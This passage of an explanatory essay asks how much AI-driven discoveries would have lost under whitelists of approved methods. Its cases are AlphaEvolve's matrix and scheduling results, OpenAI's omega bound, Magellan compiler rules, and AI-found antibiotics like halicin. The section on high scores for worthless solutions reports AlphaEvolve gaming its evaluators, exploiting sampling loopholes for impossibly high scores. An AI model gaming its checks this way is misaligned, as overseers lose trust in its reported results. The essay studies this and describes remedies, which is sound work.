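There were also 4×4 methods with fewer than 49 multiplications, but they relied on the order of multiplication not mattering. Winograd published the basic trick in 1968:

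a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ = (a₁ + b₂)(a₂ + b₁) − a₁a₂ − b₁b₂

The right-hand side has three multiplications instead of two, but a₁a₂ involves only the first matrix and b₁b₂ only the second. A program can therefore calculate a₁a₂ once and reuse it for a whole row of the answer, and do the same with b₁b₂ for a whole column. For 4×4 matrices, the products that combine entries from both matrices take 32 multiplications, and the reusable ones take 8 for each matrix. The total is 48, the same as AlphaEvolve's, and this method came a year before Strassen's paper.

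Abraham Waksman reached 46 multiplications in 1970 with a method that also divides by 2. Andreas Rosowski later reached 46 without the division. None of the three methods works on blocks. Expanding the right-hand side of Winograd's formula gives b₂a₂ where the answer needs a₂b₂, and for matrices these are usually different. The methods therefore save multiplications only once, at the level of single numbers, and don't lower the exponent.

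| 4×4 method | Multiplications | Where it works | Works on blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winograd, 1968 | 48 | order must not matter | no |
| Strassen applied twice, 1969 | 49 | any numbers | yes |
| Waksman, 1970 | 46 | order must not matter, and halving must be possible | no |
| AlphaTensor, 2022 | 47 | modulo 2 only | yes |
| AlphaEvolve, 2025 | 48 | complex numbers | yes |
| Dumas and colleagues, 2025 | 48 | wherever halving is possible | yes |

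The defensible claim is that AlphaEvolve found a method for multiplying 4×4 matrices that uses fewer than 49 multiplications, works on blocks, and isn't confined to arithmetic modulo 2. It may not have been the first such method, since Dumas and colleagues mention in a footnote that someone had previously announced a similar result.

### Removing the complex numbers

AlphaEvolve's method also gives correct answers for matrices of real numbers, but the intermediate values are complex numbers, and multiplying two complex numbers takes at least three real multiplications. This would cancel the saving except on enormous matrices.

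In June 2025, Dumas and colleagues published a version of AlphaEvolve's method whose weights are all fractions. Any correct method has many equivalents, because multiplying the matrices by other, invertible matrices beforehand and undoing this afterwards changes the weights but not the number of multiplications. For example, they turned Strassen's method, whose weights are all 0, 1 or −1, into one that uses i. They then did the reverse for AlphaEvolve's method, finding an equivalent that doesn't need i. The same technique removed the complex numbers from the 63-multiplication method for multiplying 3×4 by 4×7 matrices.

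This isn't always possible. In their 2026 paper, Dumas and colleagues add that the similar result announced earlier cannot do without complex numbers.

### Would a list have excluded the 48-multiplication method?

A whitelist of known solutions would have contained Strassen's method applied twice and excluded anything with 48 multiplications. Whether a whitelist of building blocks would have excluded AlphaEvolve's method depends on which weights it permitted. For ordinary arithmetic, AlphaTensor could choose only whole numbers from −2 to 2. It therefore could not have produced AlphaEvolve's method, which uses i, or the version by Dumas and colleagues, which uses fractions, unless an equivalent method exists with whole numbers in that range. AlphaTensor's designers restricted the weights because a game needs a limited choice of moves.

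A reasonable list of methods would probably have included complex weights. Tensor decomposition theory had allowed them for decades, and the earlier announcement suggests that at least one researcher had already used them for this problem. Numerical search was also familiar. A list that included both would have allowed AlphaEvolve's result. The improvement is a single multiplication, so a list can exclude only all of it or none of it, and this list would have excluded none.

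A stricter list, with only fractions and whole numbers, is harder to judge. The version by Dumas and colleagues proves that such a list contained an equally good solution. But they started from AlphaEvolve's method, which uses complex numbers, so a search confined to the list might not have found it. Decades of searching, some of it by computer, had not found a method with fewer than 49 multiplications and ordinary weights. The share lost in 2025 would therefore probably have been 100%.

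But the loss would have depended on whether the list's owners applied it to the search or only to the final method. If they had let the search use complex numbers and required only the final method to avoid them, Dumas and colleagues' conversion would have recovered the full improvement within weeks. If they had restricted the search itself, they could have lost the same solution permanently. A whitelist that applies only to the final output gives less protection when the search itself can cause harm, but a search for 2,304 numbers can't cause much.

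### The bound on ω in August 2026

AlphaEvolve also contributed to a better upper bound on ω. *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve* (Dupont, Eisenberger and colleagues, 2026) lowered the bound from 2.371339 to 2.371177.

Both bounds use the laser method, which Strassen introduced in the 1980s. It starts with a tensor that can be computed with few multiplications but isn't a matrix multiplication. Combining many copies of this tensor gives a larger one that contains many matrix products, but some of these share variables and so can't be treated as separate. The laser method discards parts of the larger tensor until the remaining products share no variables. The number and size of those products give a bound on ω.

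Choosing how to split the tensor and what to discard is a large optimisation problem. Any choice that satisfies the constraints proves a valid bound, though a bad choice gives a weak one. The previous record used about 25,000 adjustable numbers. Dupont and colleagues rewrote the problem so that graphics processors could handle it, and split the tensor one level further, which increased the total to about 7 million.

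Their own search program lowered the bound by about 0.000097. They then let AlphaEvolve modify the program, with each version running for about five hours on one graphics processor, and the total improvement rose to about 0.000162. They rounded the solution to fractions and checked every constraint using exact arithmetic.

AlphaEvolve's changes therefore account for about 40% of the improvement. Some of that share may come from longer computation rather than better code, because each new program started from the best solution its predecessor had found. Dupont and colleagues don't report how well their original program would have done with the same total computing time.

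A whitelist of methods would have included the laser method, the starting tensor and the optimisation problem, which all came from earlier papers. The new bound simply comes from a better solution to that problem. The team included Josh Alman and Virginia Vassilevska Williams, who had helped set the previous record. Dupont and colleagues thought this approach might yield further modest gains, but larger ones would probably need new mathematical ideas.

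### A bound of 9/4 from outside the list

Such an idea appeared within two months, when OpenAI released a proof in October 2026 that ω is at most 9/4, or 2.25. Kasanmascheff reports in *OpenAI Claims to Have Found the Fundamental Speed Limit of Matrix Multiplication* that OpenAI credits its papers on the subject to an unnamed internal AI model. The new bound is about 0.121 lower than the August bound, an improvement roughly 750 times as large as the one in August.

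Li (2026), in *Semidirect sums of tensors and the matrix multiplication exponent*, explains how OpenAI's proof overcame an obstacle that Don Coppersmith and Shmuel Winograd described in 1990. In the tensor Strassen first used, the same index numbers the rows in some of the matrix products and the columns in others, so the products don't fit together into one larger product, which would be more useful than the separate ones. Li regards the later development of the laser method as a long struggle against this obstacle. OpenAI's proof shows that the products can be merged, with a loss that becomes negligible as the number of copies grows. Applying this step once to Strassen's original tensor lowers his bound from 2.479 to 2.322, which is already lower than every bound obtained with the laser method.

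OpenAI's proof did not construct an algorithm. Pass (2026) supplied one in *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings*, building on a trick for multiplying polynomials. Suppose a program needs the products of a polynomial A with P₁, P₂, P₃ and so on. It instead multiplies A by the differences P₁ − zP₂, P₂ − zP₃ and so on, where multiplying by z shifts every coefficient along by one place. If it shifts the results by suitable amounts and adds them, the products in the middle cancel, leaving A × P₁ at one end and the last product at the other. The program can work out the rest from these. The gap between the two ends has room for part of one more product, so the program gets c + 2 results from c multiplications, though one result is only partial and the polynomials it multiplies are slightly longer.

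Pass repeats the trick in many variables until it yields a formula of the same type as Strassen's, but for much larger blocks and with an exponent as close to 9/4 as desired. He calls the algorithm "galactic" because its hidden constants are enormous. It therefore has no practical value for any matrix a computer could store.

A whitelist would, however, have held back the mathematics. Suppose the list in August 2026 contained the laser method applied to Coppersmith and Winograd's tensors, the basis of every record since 1990. In 2015, Andris Ambainis, Yuval Filmus and François Le Gall proved that even a broad generalisation of this approach could not give a bound below 2.3078. The list would therefore have excluded at least (2.3078 − 2.25) / (2.371177 − 2.25), or 48%, of the improvement.

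The true share is probably close to 100%. OpenAI released three preprints that led up to 9/4, and the first stayed with the laser method. Li describes that preprint as technically involved and says it improved the previous bound only slightly. If the same model produced all three, the first is close to the restricted search that most other cases lack.

Here too, whether a list would have excluded the new step depends on how broadly its entries were written. Li points out that the proof of the step is an unusual application of the laser method, related to a technique in Coppersmith and Winograd's 1990 paper, so a list that included "the laser method" might have allowed it. But the published versions of the method kept the products separate because nobody knew how to merge them. An expert who wrote down how the method worked would have described discarding the overlaps, and a program limited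 to those steps could not have reached 9/4.

An approver could at least have checked the unlisted proof. By the end of November, Li had written a shorter proof and Pass had produced an independent construction.

OpenAI's next claim, released in a preprint on 24 November 2026, was that no algorithm can have an exponent below 9/4, which would mean that nothing outside the list remains to be found. Kasanmascheff reports that the mathematician Zhi-Wei Sun claims the optimal exponent is 2, so at least one of the claims is wrong. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves 50-year-old computer science problem* reports that a computer-checked version covers part of OpenAI's matrix multiplication result, but that independent specialists had not confirmed the full argument as of early December.

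## AlphaEvolve in Google's computing systems and on 67 mathematical problems

AlphaEvolve's matrix multiplication algorithms have no known practical use, but Google has used some of the program's other discoveries. The white paper *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) describes a rule for assigning jobs to machines, a rule for dividing up matrix multiplications, a faster version of one step in a language model, and a simpler chip circuit. The first three save machine time, so their value is easier to state than the value of a Go move or a cap set. Google produced all the figures and did all the checks itself. In *Some comments on AlphaEvolve*, Davis (2025) called the gains impressive but wrote that Google had published too little for him to evaluate them in depth.

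### Assigning jobs to machines

Google's scheduling system, Borg, decides which machine in a data centre runs each incoming job. Every job needs processor capacity and memory. If a machine runs out of memory while half its processors are idle, no other job can use those processors, and engineers call them stranded. Assigning jobs to machines resembles the bin packing problem that FunSearch worked on, except that each item has two sizes.

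Borg first works out which machines are available and able to run the job. A formula then scores each of them, and Borg picks the highest score, subject to some other objectives. An early version of AlphaEvolve started from the formula Google was already using and arrived at this one:

score = −(c + m + m/c + c/m)

Here c is the share of the machine's free processor capacity that the job would take, and m is the share of its free memory. The last two terms add up to 2 when c and m are equal and to more when they differ. Equal shares leave free processor capacity and free memory in the same proportion as before, so neither is likely to run out long before the other. The first two terms favour machines with more free capacity and memory.

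Suppose a job needs 2 processors and 8 gigabytes of memory:

| Machine | Free processors | Free memory | c | m | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 16 GB | 0.5 | 0.5 | −3.0 |
| B | 4 | 64 GB | 0.5 | 0.125 | −4.9 |
| C | 8 | 32 GB | 0.25 | 0.25 | −2.5 |

The job goes to machine C. Machine B scores worst because the job would leave it with 2 processors and 56 gigabytes of memory, and much of that memory would probably be stranded.

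During the search, a simulator scored each candidate formula on historical records of Google's jobs and machines. Engineers then tested the best formula on recent records that the search had not used, and rolled it out to every data centre. According to Novikov and colleagues, later measurements agreed with the simulator, and the formula recovers an average of 0.7% of Google's computing resources. Google DeepMind's public announcement, *AlphaEvolve* (2025), adds that the formula had been in use for over a year.

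Google chose the formula over deep reinforcement learning, which would have trained a neural network by trial and error to do the scheduling. The formula performed better and was easier to understand, debug, predict and deploy. A network can represent far more scoring rules than one line of arithmetic, but that wider range apparently brought no benefit here.

Google already scored each machine by its free processors and memory and the job's needs, so a whitelist of methods could have included this approach. If it had, the list would have allowed the new formula, and none of the gain would have been lost. A narrower list might have permitted only the old formula with different constants, and nobody has reported how well that would have worked.

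Borg's set of suitable machines is itself a whitelist. Google left open how the formula ranked those machines but did not let it add others, so a bad formula could waste capacity but could not send a job to a machine unable to run it.

### Tiles, attention and a chip circuit

Training Google's Gemini language models involves multiplying very large matrices on TPUs, Google's own AI chips. A short, heavily used program called a kernel splits each multiplication into tiles. The best tile size balances calculating against moving data, and depends on the shape of the matrices, the chip's memory and what else the program is doing.

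Engineers had two familiar ways to choose tile sizes. They could run an automatic search for each matrix shape, which interrupts their work whenever a shape changes, or write one rule for all shapes. AlphaEvolve produced a rule. The evaluator timed each candidate on real TPUs, using half of the matrix shapes Google had collected from the kernel's users, and engineers kept the other half for testing. On average, the new rule made the kernel 23% faster than the engineers' own rule had. Gemini's training time fell by 1%, which implies that the kernel had taken up about 4% to 5% of it. The rule only chooses tile sizes, so it cannot change what the kernel calculates.

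The automatic search could also have picked any tile size the rule picks, and would probably have found one about as good for any given shape. Limiting Google to a list with both familiar methods on it would therefore have added little running time. The discovery mainly saved engineers' time. The white paper says that days of automated experiments replaced several months of work, although the announcement says they replaced weeks of work.

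A list of approved solutions would not have prevented the improvement to the chip circuit either. AlphaEvolve removed some unnecessary bits from an arithmetic circuit that engineers had already optimised heavily. TPU designers confirmed that the circuit still worked, and Google included the change in an upcoming chip. But Novikov and colleagues acknowledge that standard design software, which runs at a later stage, independently found the same improvement.

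It is less clear whether a list of approved solutions would have excluded the faster attention kernel. Attention is the step in which a language model calculates how relevant each part of a text is to the others. AlphaEvolve directly edited the code that a compiler had produced for this step, which engineers don't normally do because the compiler has already optimised it. The kernel became 32% faster, and the code that prepares its inputs and handles its outputs became 15% faster. The evaluator compared every version with the original code on random inputs, and human experts confirmed that the final version was correct for all possible inputs. The white paper does not say that Google deployed the new code.

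A whitelist of code that engineers normally edit would have excluded this speed-up, but a whitelist of methods might have allowed it. Novikov and colleagues say that better decisions about memory access and the order of calculations can save a lot of time at this level, and both are ordinary kinds of optimisation. They do not say which edits produced the speed-up.

### A compiler rule, with and without a list

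Magellan, a project that uses AlphaEvolve to write rules for compilers, came closer to the restricted search that the test requires. Chen, Novikov and colleagues (2025) introduced it in an October talk and gave fuller results in the paper *Magellan* (2026).

One rule concerns inlining, in which the compiler replaces a call to a function with a copy of the function's code. Copying tends to make a program bigger, but it can also let the compiler delete code elsewhere, such as the original function if the program calls it only once. The LLVM compiler has a handwritten rule for deciding which calls to inline.

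Magellan ran two searches, each lasting a day and a half, for a better rule to make one of Google's search applications smaller. In the first, the rule could use only a list of 38 facts about each call, which engineers had earlier selected as inputs for a neural network. In the second, it could use any information LLVM provides. The rule from the restricted search made the application 4.27% smaller than LLVM's own rule did, and the rule from the free search made it 5.23% smaller. The restriction therefore lost 0.96 of the 5.23 percentage points, or 18% of the reduction.

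This is a whitelist of building blocks that predates the discovery, so it passes the date check. The restricted search improved faster at first and then levelled off, so the list might have helped if the deadline had been earlier. Without the list, over 65% of the rules the language model proposed were invalid. Adding a separate program to tune the numbers in each rule cut this to 13%.

The neural network, which Google had trained about two years earlier on the same 38 facts, provides a second estimate of the share lost. Across more than ten programs, it reduced size by an average of 8.52% compared with LLVM's rule, while Magellan's unrestricted rule achieved 8.79%. By this estimate, only 3% of the reduction is lost. The training data and methods were different, so this isn't a true restricted search, but it shows that the list contained a solution almost as good.

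Magellan's rule has 143 lines of code, compared with 2,115 for LLVM's. LLVM's rule keeps programs small by inlining less, while Magellan's readily inlines functions that are called only once or that don't modify anything, because this often lets the compiler delete more code than the inlining adds. Chen and colleagues warn that a rule that also had to account for speed might not be as short. As in Borg, a separate check comes first, and the compiler applies the rule only to calls that it can legally inline, so no rule can make the program incorrect.

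Improving speed was harder than reducing size. One Gemini model started from a rule that never inlined anything, and its rules stopped improving when they were still 2.4% slower than LLVM's. A newer model had only matched LLVM's rule after about a week. It beat LLVM's rule only when it started from the older model's best rule.

### Deployment results from 2026

A year after the first announcement, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) listed further results. Spanner, Google's distributed database, writes data to storage more than once as it reorganises its files. AlphaEvolve refined the rule for reorganising them, which cut the amount written per request by 20%. Google also credits AlphaEvolve with insights that reduced the storage space Google's software takes up by nearly 9%, probably the same result as Magellan's 8.79%. In two days, AlphaEvolve found better rules for deciding what to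 keep in fast memory, work that had previously taken people months. The logistics company FM Logistic reported routes 10.4% more efficient than its earlier optimised ones, saving over 15,000 kilometres a year.

Most of these are better versions of rules that the companies already had. The most likely exception is another TPU circuit, which Jeff Dean, Google DeepMind's chief scientist, calls "so counterintuitive yet efficient" that Google built it into its next chips. Engineers might well have left such a design off a list of approved solutions. Google did not describe the circuit in the announcement, so readers cannot compare it with older designs.

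### The 67 problems

In November 2025, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano, Tao and Wagner published *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, which covers 67 solved and unsolved problems from analysis, combinatorics, geometry and number theory. In most of them, the goal is to find the best possible value of some number, so a program can score each attempt. Some problems came from colleagues, and one came from an AI search of the literature. The team reported every problem it tried, including those it attempted only briefly. Davis had asked for this in June, because Google had at first published only the 13 problems on which AlphaEvolve set a record.

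AlphaEvolve matched the best known result in most cases and improved on it in several. On an earlier set of more than 50 problems, according to the white paper, AlphaEvolve matched the record in 75% of cases and beat it in 20%. The larger study also includes clear failures. For one inequality whose exact constant is about 1.5675, AlphaEvolve reached 1.508 by itself and about 1.533 with hints. It found no counterexample to several famous conjectures, though there may be none.

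The most publicised record is for the kissing number in 11 dimensions, which is the most balls that can touch a central ball of the same size without overlapping. In two dimensions the kissing number is 6, since six coins fit around a seventh, and in three it is 12. In 11 dimensions, AlphaEvolve raised the best known number from 592 to 593, and the proven upper limit is 868. The evaluator added up the overlaps between 593 balls, and AlphaEvolve looked for search programs that could bring the total almost to zero. A mathematical argument then showed that an arrangement with no overlaps existed nearby.

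Davis doubted that this was very significant. He thought the paper by Mikhail Ganzhinov that had reached 592 was more interesting and more likely to lead to further results. That paper is a 26-page study of symmetry, and the 11-dimensional result takes up one paragraph of it. But Davis's objection is about what mathematicians learn from the arrangement, and a whitelist that excluded the arrangement would still have lost the extra ball.

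### Surprises, hints and later improvements

One result corrected the mathematicians on a problem about polynomials whose roots (the points where they equal zero) add up to zero. The problem is to determine how large the critical points, where the slope is zero, can be relative to the roots. In one version, the goal is to find the smallest number α such that the sum of the fourth powers of the critical points is never more than α times the sum of the fourth powers of the roots. For polynomials of degree 5, the team believed α was 0.6.

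AlphaEvolve failed to reach 0.6, and its results suggested a lower value, which surprised the team. Its best polynomials had two different roots, each repeated about equally often. For example, a polynomial of degree 5 can have the roots 2, 2, 2, −3 and −3, which add up to zero. Its critical points are then 2, 2, −3 and −1. The fourth powers of the critical points add up to 114 and those of the roots add up to 210, so the ratio is 0.543. A ratio of 0.6 would need five real roots of equal size, some positive and some negative, but an odd number of these cannot add up to zero. The mathematicians had overlooked this. The mathematician Tang later proved that the lower value is correct.

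AlphaEvolve also found unusual constructions for a version of the Kakeya needle problem, in which thin triangles with different slopes must be placed so that they overlap as much as possible and cover little area. The standard construction, by Uri Keich, uses binary digits to set the positions. AlphaEvolve beat it within one or two hours for particular numbers of triangles, mostly with irregular arrangements that lacked the repeating patterns of earlier constructions. A list limited to repeating patterns would have excluded these arrangements. But when the team asked for a short general rule, AlphaEvolve's suggestions did worse than Keich's construction for large numbers of triangles. The team then suggested Keich's construction as a starting point, and AlphaEvolve extended it to numbers of triangles that Keich's version had not covered.

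Familiar methods also helped with difference bases. A difference base is a set of whole numbers whose differences include every number from 1 to n. Its score is the square of the set's size, divided by n, and lower is better. The set 0, 1, 4, 6 works for n = 6 and scores 16/6, or about 2.67. The record was 2.6571, from a set of 128 numbers. AlphaEvolve could not beat it until the team showed it code for a known construction called Singer difference sets. It then reached 2.6390. A list of methods would have included that construction, though a list without it would have prevented the improvement.

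A hint can help even if it contains no method. One problem asks for the smallest set of a certain kind, called a Nikodym set, among q² points. Without a hint, AlphaEvolve found sets that left out on the order of q log q points. After the team told it that leaving out about q^1.5 was possible, it soon found sets that did so. For q near 10,000, ignoring constant factors, that means leaving out roughly a million points instead of 100,000. The experiment supports the earlier caution about treating later results as a restricted search.

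Other people soon improved on some of the records. One problem is to find how closely a function built by combining a non-negative function with itself can resemble a flat block, which would score 1. AlphaEvolve raised the record from 0.8892 to 0.8962 in a quick experiment. Boyer and Li independently reached 0.9016 with gradient-based methods, the familiar kind of numerical search from which AlphaEvolve had started in matrix multiplication. If these methods were on the list, the share lost was about −77%. The team then ran AlphaEvolve for longer, and it also turned to gradient-based methods, combined them with other heuristics, and reached 0.961. Measured against Boyer and Li's result, the share lost is now 83%, though some of this may come from extra computing time.

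*CodeEvolve* (2025) presents an open-source system that also matched or beat AlphaEvolve's reported results on five of nine benchmarks. Some records have lasted longer. On a related problem about functions, the mathematician Damek Davis tried many optimisation methods but could not improve on AlphaEvolve's result.

Tao and his co-authors conclude that AlphaEvolve excels at finding constructions "already within reach of current mathematics" that nobody had found because combining the right standard ideas took too much time. They suspect it is the wrong tool for problems that need a deep new insight. One example of such a construction comes from the finite field Kakeya problem, which *Measuring Progress in Reasoning Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (2026) mentions among the study's improvements. In four dimensions, AlphaEvolve's construction was close to one already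 published, although the team had not shown AlphaEvolve that paper. A whitelist of methods would probably have excluded few of these results if it let people combine the methods freely.

Ernest Davis likewise called the range of problems the system can address "remarkably narrow", though he thought it could become a useful tool for certain optimisation problems. A user must be able to express the problem as code and score the answers automatically. Davis also saw no evidence that the system would help science outside mathematics. Google DeepMind has since reported that the system cut errors in detecting genetic variants by 30% and produced quantum circuits with a tenth of the previous error. If those results hold up, they weaken that last objection, but they too come from problems with a measurable score.

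### High scores for worthless solutions

A score is useful only if the evaluator measures the right thing. The 67-problem study describes a "cheating phenomenon" in which AlphaEvolve found loopholes instead of real solutions. The clearest example is the first problem the team tried, where AlphaEvolve could propose any function and the evaluator estimated areas under curves numerically. Every search eventually produced a highly irregular function that exploited the estimates and received an impossibly high score.

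For example, suppose an evaluator estimates the area under a curve from its height at 100 points. It would give the same result for a function that equals 1 everywhere and one that equals 1 at those points and 0 everywhere else, although the area under the second is 0. Similar loopholes appeared when an evaluator checked that a function was positive only at selected points, and when it relied on answers from cheap language models.

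No mathematician would have listed these functions, but they had no value, so nothing would have been lost by excluding them. The team could tell that the scores were invalid because earlier mathematicians had proved an upper limit. No known theorem gives the highest possible saving in a data centre, which is one reason Google tested its scheduling formula on new records and then measured the results after deployment.

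One remedy is a better evaluator. For another problem, the team used both a quick test with rounded numbers and a slower one with exact fractions. The other remedy is a whitelist. Tao and his co-authors write that if they tried the first problem again, they would permit only bounded step functions, which are flat on each of a series of intervals of fixed width. An evaluator can calculate the area under such a function exactly, so AlphaEvolve could not exploit gaps between sample points. The same restriction had not prevented it from setting records on the related problems about functions.

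The team had also limited that first search to improving each function through a fixed set of simple transformations. They blame this restriction for the poor results. In later experiments they let AlphaEvolve write its own search methods and limited only the functions it could submit.

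## Halicin and the search for antibiotics unlike known ones

In most of the cases so far, the hard part was working out what experts would have listed. That is easier for antibiotics, because chemists sorted them into classes long before anyone used AI to look for new ones. The members of a class share a core structure, and chemists vary the atoms around it to make a drug stronger, less toxic or harder for bacteria to resist. The β-lactams, which include penicillin, came from microbes, as did the aminoglycosides, polymyxins and glycopeptides. Quinolones, oxazolidinones and sulfa drugs are entirely synthetic.

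A cautious designer might limit an AI system to these classes, since doctors already know their side effects. But bacteria that resist one member of a class often resist others too, so a drug from a new class can be much more useful than another β-lactam. By 2020 such drugs were very hard to find. Stokes, Yang and colleagues write in *A deep learning approach to antibiotic discovery* (2020) that laboratories screening soil microbes kept finding the same molecules, and that mass testing of synthetic ones had produced no new clinical antibiotic since the 1980s. James Collins of MIT, who led the work, wanted "novel chemistries with novel mechanisms of action", according to The Swaddle's *AI Spots a New Antibiotic Effective Against Deadly, Drug‑Resistant Bacteria*. His team's search led to halicin, which other researchers had been studying as a possible diabetes treatment.

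### Scoring similarity

Stokes and colleagues measured how far a molecule was from the known antibiotics by its Tanimoto similarity to each of them. A program goes through the atoms of a molecule and records the substructures around each one, up to two bonds away. The similarity of two molecules is then

similarity = substructures found in both / different substructures found in either

Suppose one molecule has 30 substructures, another has 25, and they share 11. Together they have 30 + 25 − 11 = 44 different substructures, so their similarity is 11/44, or 0.25. Similarity ranges from 0, for molecules that share no substructures, to 1, for molecules that share all of them.

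Halicin's similarity to the nearest known antibiotic, metronidazole, is about 0.21. It is closer to nithiamide, a drug against single-celled parasites, at about 0.37.

### From 2,335 molecules to halicin

The team first tested 2,335 molecules, mostly approved drugs and natural products, on the gut bacterium *E. coli*. Of these, 120 cut its growth by at least 80%. The team then trained a neural network on the results to estimate, from a molecule's structure, the probability that it will stop *E. coli* growing.

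The network treats a molecule as a set of atoms joined by bonds. Each bond starts with numbers that describe it and its surroundings. In each of five rounds, the network updates these numbers using those of neighbouring bonds, so they come to reflect larger pieces of the molecule. It then adds up the final numbers to describe the whole molecule. The team added 200 standard chemical properties to this description and averaged the predictions of 20 networks. The training labels recorded only whether a molecule had worked, not its class or how it killed bacteria.

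Next, the team ranked the 6,111 molecules of the Drug Repurposing Hub, a library of compounds at various stages of research for human diseases. They tested the top and bottom of the ranking in the laboratory, and later did the same with a library of anti-tuberculosis compounds. They also ranked part of ZINC15, a virtual collection of about 1.5 billion molecules, but from it they tested only 23 molecules that had high scores and did not resemble known antibiotics. The results were:

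| Library | Molecules ranked | Molecules tested | Active |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug Repurposing Hub, highest-ranked | 6,111 | 99 | 51 (52%) |
| Drug Repurposing Hub, lowest-ranked | 6,111 | 63 | 2 (3%) |
| Anti-tuberculosis library, highest-ranked | 9,997 | 200 | 0 |
| Anti-tuberculosis library, lowest-ranked | 9,997 | 100 | 0 |
| ZINC15, high scores and unlike known antibiotics | 107 million | 23 | 8 (35%) |

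The failure of all 200 molecules in the third row was unsurprising, because the network had scored even the best of them only 0.37, compared with 0.97 for the best in the first library. The last row uses a looser standard than the others, counting a molecule as active if it inhibited any of five species.

From the 51 active molecules, the team looked for compounds that were still in preclinical research or human trials, had low predicted toxicity and did not resemble the training molecules. Halicin met all three conditions. The network had ranked it 89th, so a laboratory that could test only the top 80 would have missed it. Four of the team's five other models placed it between 273rd and 1,987th. These four included all three models that relied on standard fingerprints of a molecule's substructures. This fits the remark in *A Computational Workflow Integrating Explainable AI and Database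 Mining* that traditional models often fail on structurally new compounds.

Conventional screening can handle hundreds of thousands of molecules, so a laboratory could have found halicin's effect on *E. coli* by testing all 6,111 in the hub. The network saved work there, but it also ranked 107 million molecules from ZINC15 in four days, more than anyone could have tested.

### What halicin did to bacteria and in mice

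Halicin stopped *E. coli* growing at a concentration of 2 micrograms per millilitre. Genes that protect the bacterium from five other kinds of antibiotic did not protect it from halicin. Halicin also killed dormant *E. coli*, which ampicillin could not, and it worked against tuberculosis bacteria and many drug-resistant samples from patients. It did not work against *Pseudomonas aeruginosa*, possibly because it could not get through that bacterium's membrane.

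Bacteria store energy by pumping protons out through their membrane, which creates a difference in acidity and a voltage between the inside and the outside. Halicin seems to work by collapsing the difference in acidity. Stokes and colleagues found that it weakened tetracycline, which depends on this difference to enter the cell, and strengthened kanamycin, which depends mainly on the voltage. This fits the proposed mechanism, because cells that lose one part of the energy store compensate by increasing the other. The team suspects that halicin binds iron before reaching the membrane.

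In the first mouse experiment, the team infected wounds with a strain of *Acinetobacter baumannii* that resists the antibiotics doctors generally use against it. After a day of treatment with a halicin cream, five of six mice had no detectable bacteria. The sixth had about 100,000 bacteria per gram of tissue, compared with about 100 million in mice that received the cream without halicin. In the second experiment, halicin cleared a gut infection with *Clostridioides difficile* from all four treated mice within 96 hours. Metronidazole, a standard treatment, did no better than a placebo.

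### Compounds designed from scratch

In 2023 Stokes, Collins and others reported abaucin, which they found with a network trained on tests against *A. baumannii*. Abaucin, which also came from the Drug Repurposing Hub, inhibits that species but few others. In the same year, an improved model was used to find a new class of antibacterial compounds in a much larger library, according to Fierce Biotech's *Generative AI models build new antibiotics starting from a single atom*.

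A search of a library can only find molecules that someone has already made or written down. The largest libraries hold about 10¹¹ molecules, while estimates of the number of possible drug-like molecules run to about 10⁶⁰. In *A generative deep learning approach to de novo antibiotic design*, Krishnan, Anahtar and colleagues (2025) therefore used programs to design new molecules in two ways.

To find a drug for gonorrhoea, researchers scored more than 45 million small fragments and removed those that looked toxic or had a similarity of 0.5 or more to any of 559 known antibacterial compounds. They chose one fragment that had turned up in two active molecules, and two programs built millions of larger molecules around it. One program repeatedly added, replaced or removed groups of atoms and kept the versions with the best predicted activity. The other, a neural network trained on about 1.7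 million known compounds, grew the fragment atom by atom. Chemists tried to make 27 of the designs and succeeded with two. One of these, NG1, stopped the growth of the gonorrhoea bacterium at a concentration of 0.5 micrograms per millilitre. In mice, it reduced the number of bacteria roughly a thousandfold.

In the second approach, the designs did not have to contain a particular fragment. The team obtained 22 of them, and six worked against *Staphylococcus aureus*. The best, DN1, reduced a drug-resistant skin infection in mice about tenfold.

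Krishnan and colleagues report that seven of 24 synthesised compounds were active. This count leaves out 16 others that the team designed around a simplified version of another fragment because the original designs were too expensive to make. Only one of the 16 was active, and only at the highest concentration tested. Including them lowers the hit rate from 29% to 20%.

A program that designs molecules can still produce ones similar to known classes. Köllen, Schuh and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Deep Learning Pipeline Yields Potent Gram-Negative Antibiotics*, also designed active compounds, but these are close relatives of the nitrofurans, a class doctors have used for decades.

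### How new are these molecules?

Halicin is less unusual than a similarity of 0.21 suggests. The review *Deep learning and generative methods in cheminformatics and chemical biology* agrees that it is structurally far from known antibiotics, but notes that halicin, metronidazole and nitrofurantoin all have a nitro group (one nitrogen and two oxygen atoms) on a five-atom ring, although halicin's ring is different.

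The Tanimoto score can make such a difference look large. In a five-atom ring, no atom is more than two bonds from any other, so replacing one atom changes a recorded substructure around every atom of the ring. The score treats the changed substructures as entirely different from the old ones, although a chemist would see two similar rings. The cut-off is also arbitrary. One of the two most promising molecules from ZINC15 has features of both quinolones and sulfa drugs, but it qualified because its similarity score of 0.39 was just below the team's limit of 0.4.

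Similar molecules may work differently, so Stokes and colleagues also tested halicin on *E. coli* without the genes for NfsA and NfsB, two enzymes that turn nitrofurans into their active form. These bacteria resist nitrofurantoin, but halicin worked as well on them as on bacteria with the genes, which is good evidence that it doesn't depend on those two enzymes. The result doesn't rule out a related route, because the review *Nitrofurans* describes a third activating enzyme, which researchers identified only in 2019.

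*Safety and efficacy evaluation of halicin as an effective drug* reports tentative evidence of such an overlap. After *S. aureus* had been exposed to low doses of halicin for 90 days, stopping its growth took eight times as much of the drug as before. The resistant bacteria had a mutation in *nadE*, a gene that also matters for resistance to metronidazole, halicin's nearest neighbour among the antibiotics. But this was one of 18 mutations in protein-coding regions, and the study did not show that it caused the resistance.

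The case for a new mechanism is stronger for NG1. It appears to act on LptA, a protein that helps build the bacterium's outer membrane. Other researchers had proposed LptA as a target, but no existing drug acted on it. A list of approved targets would have excluded NG1 if it covered only those that existing drugs act on, but not if it also covered proposed ones.

### A dish, a mouse and a patient

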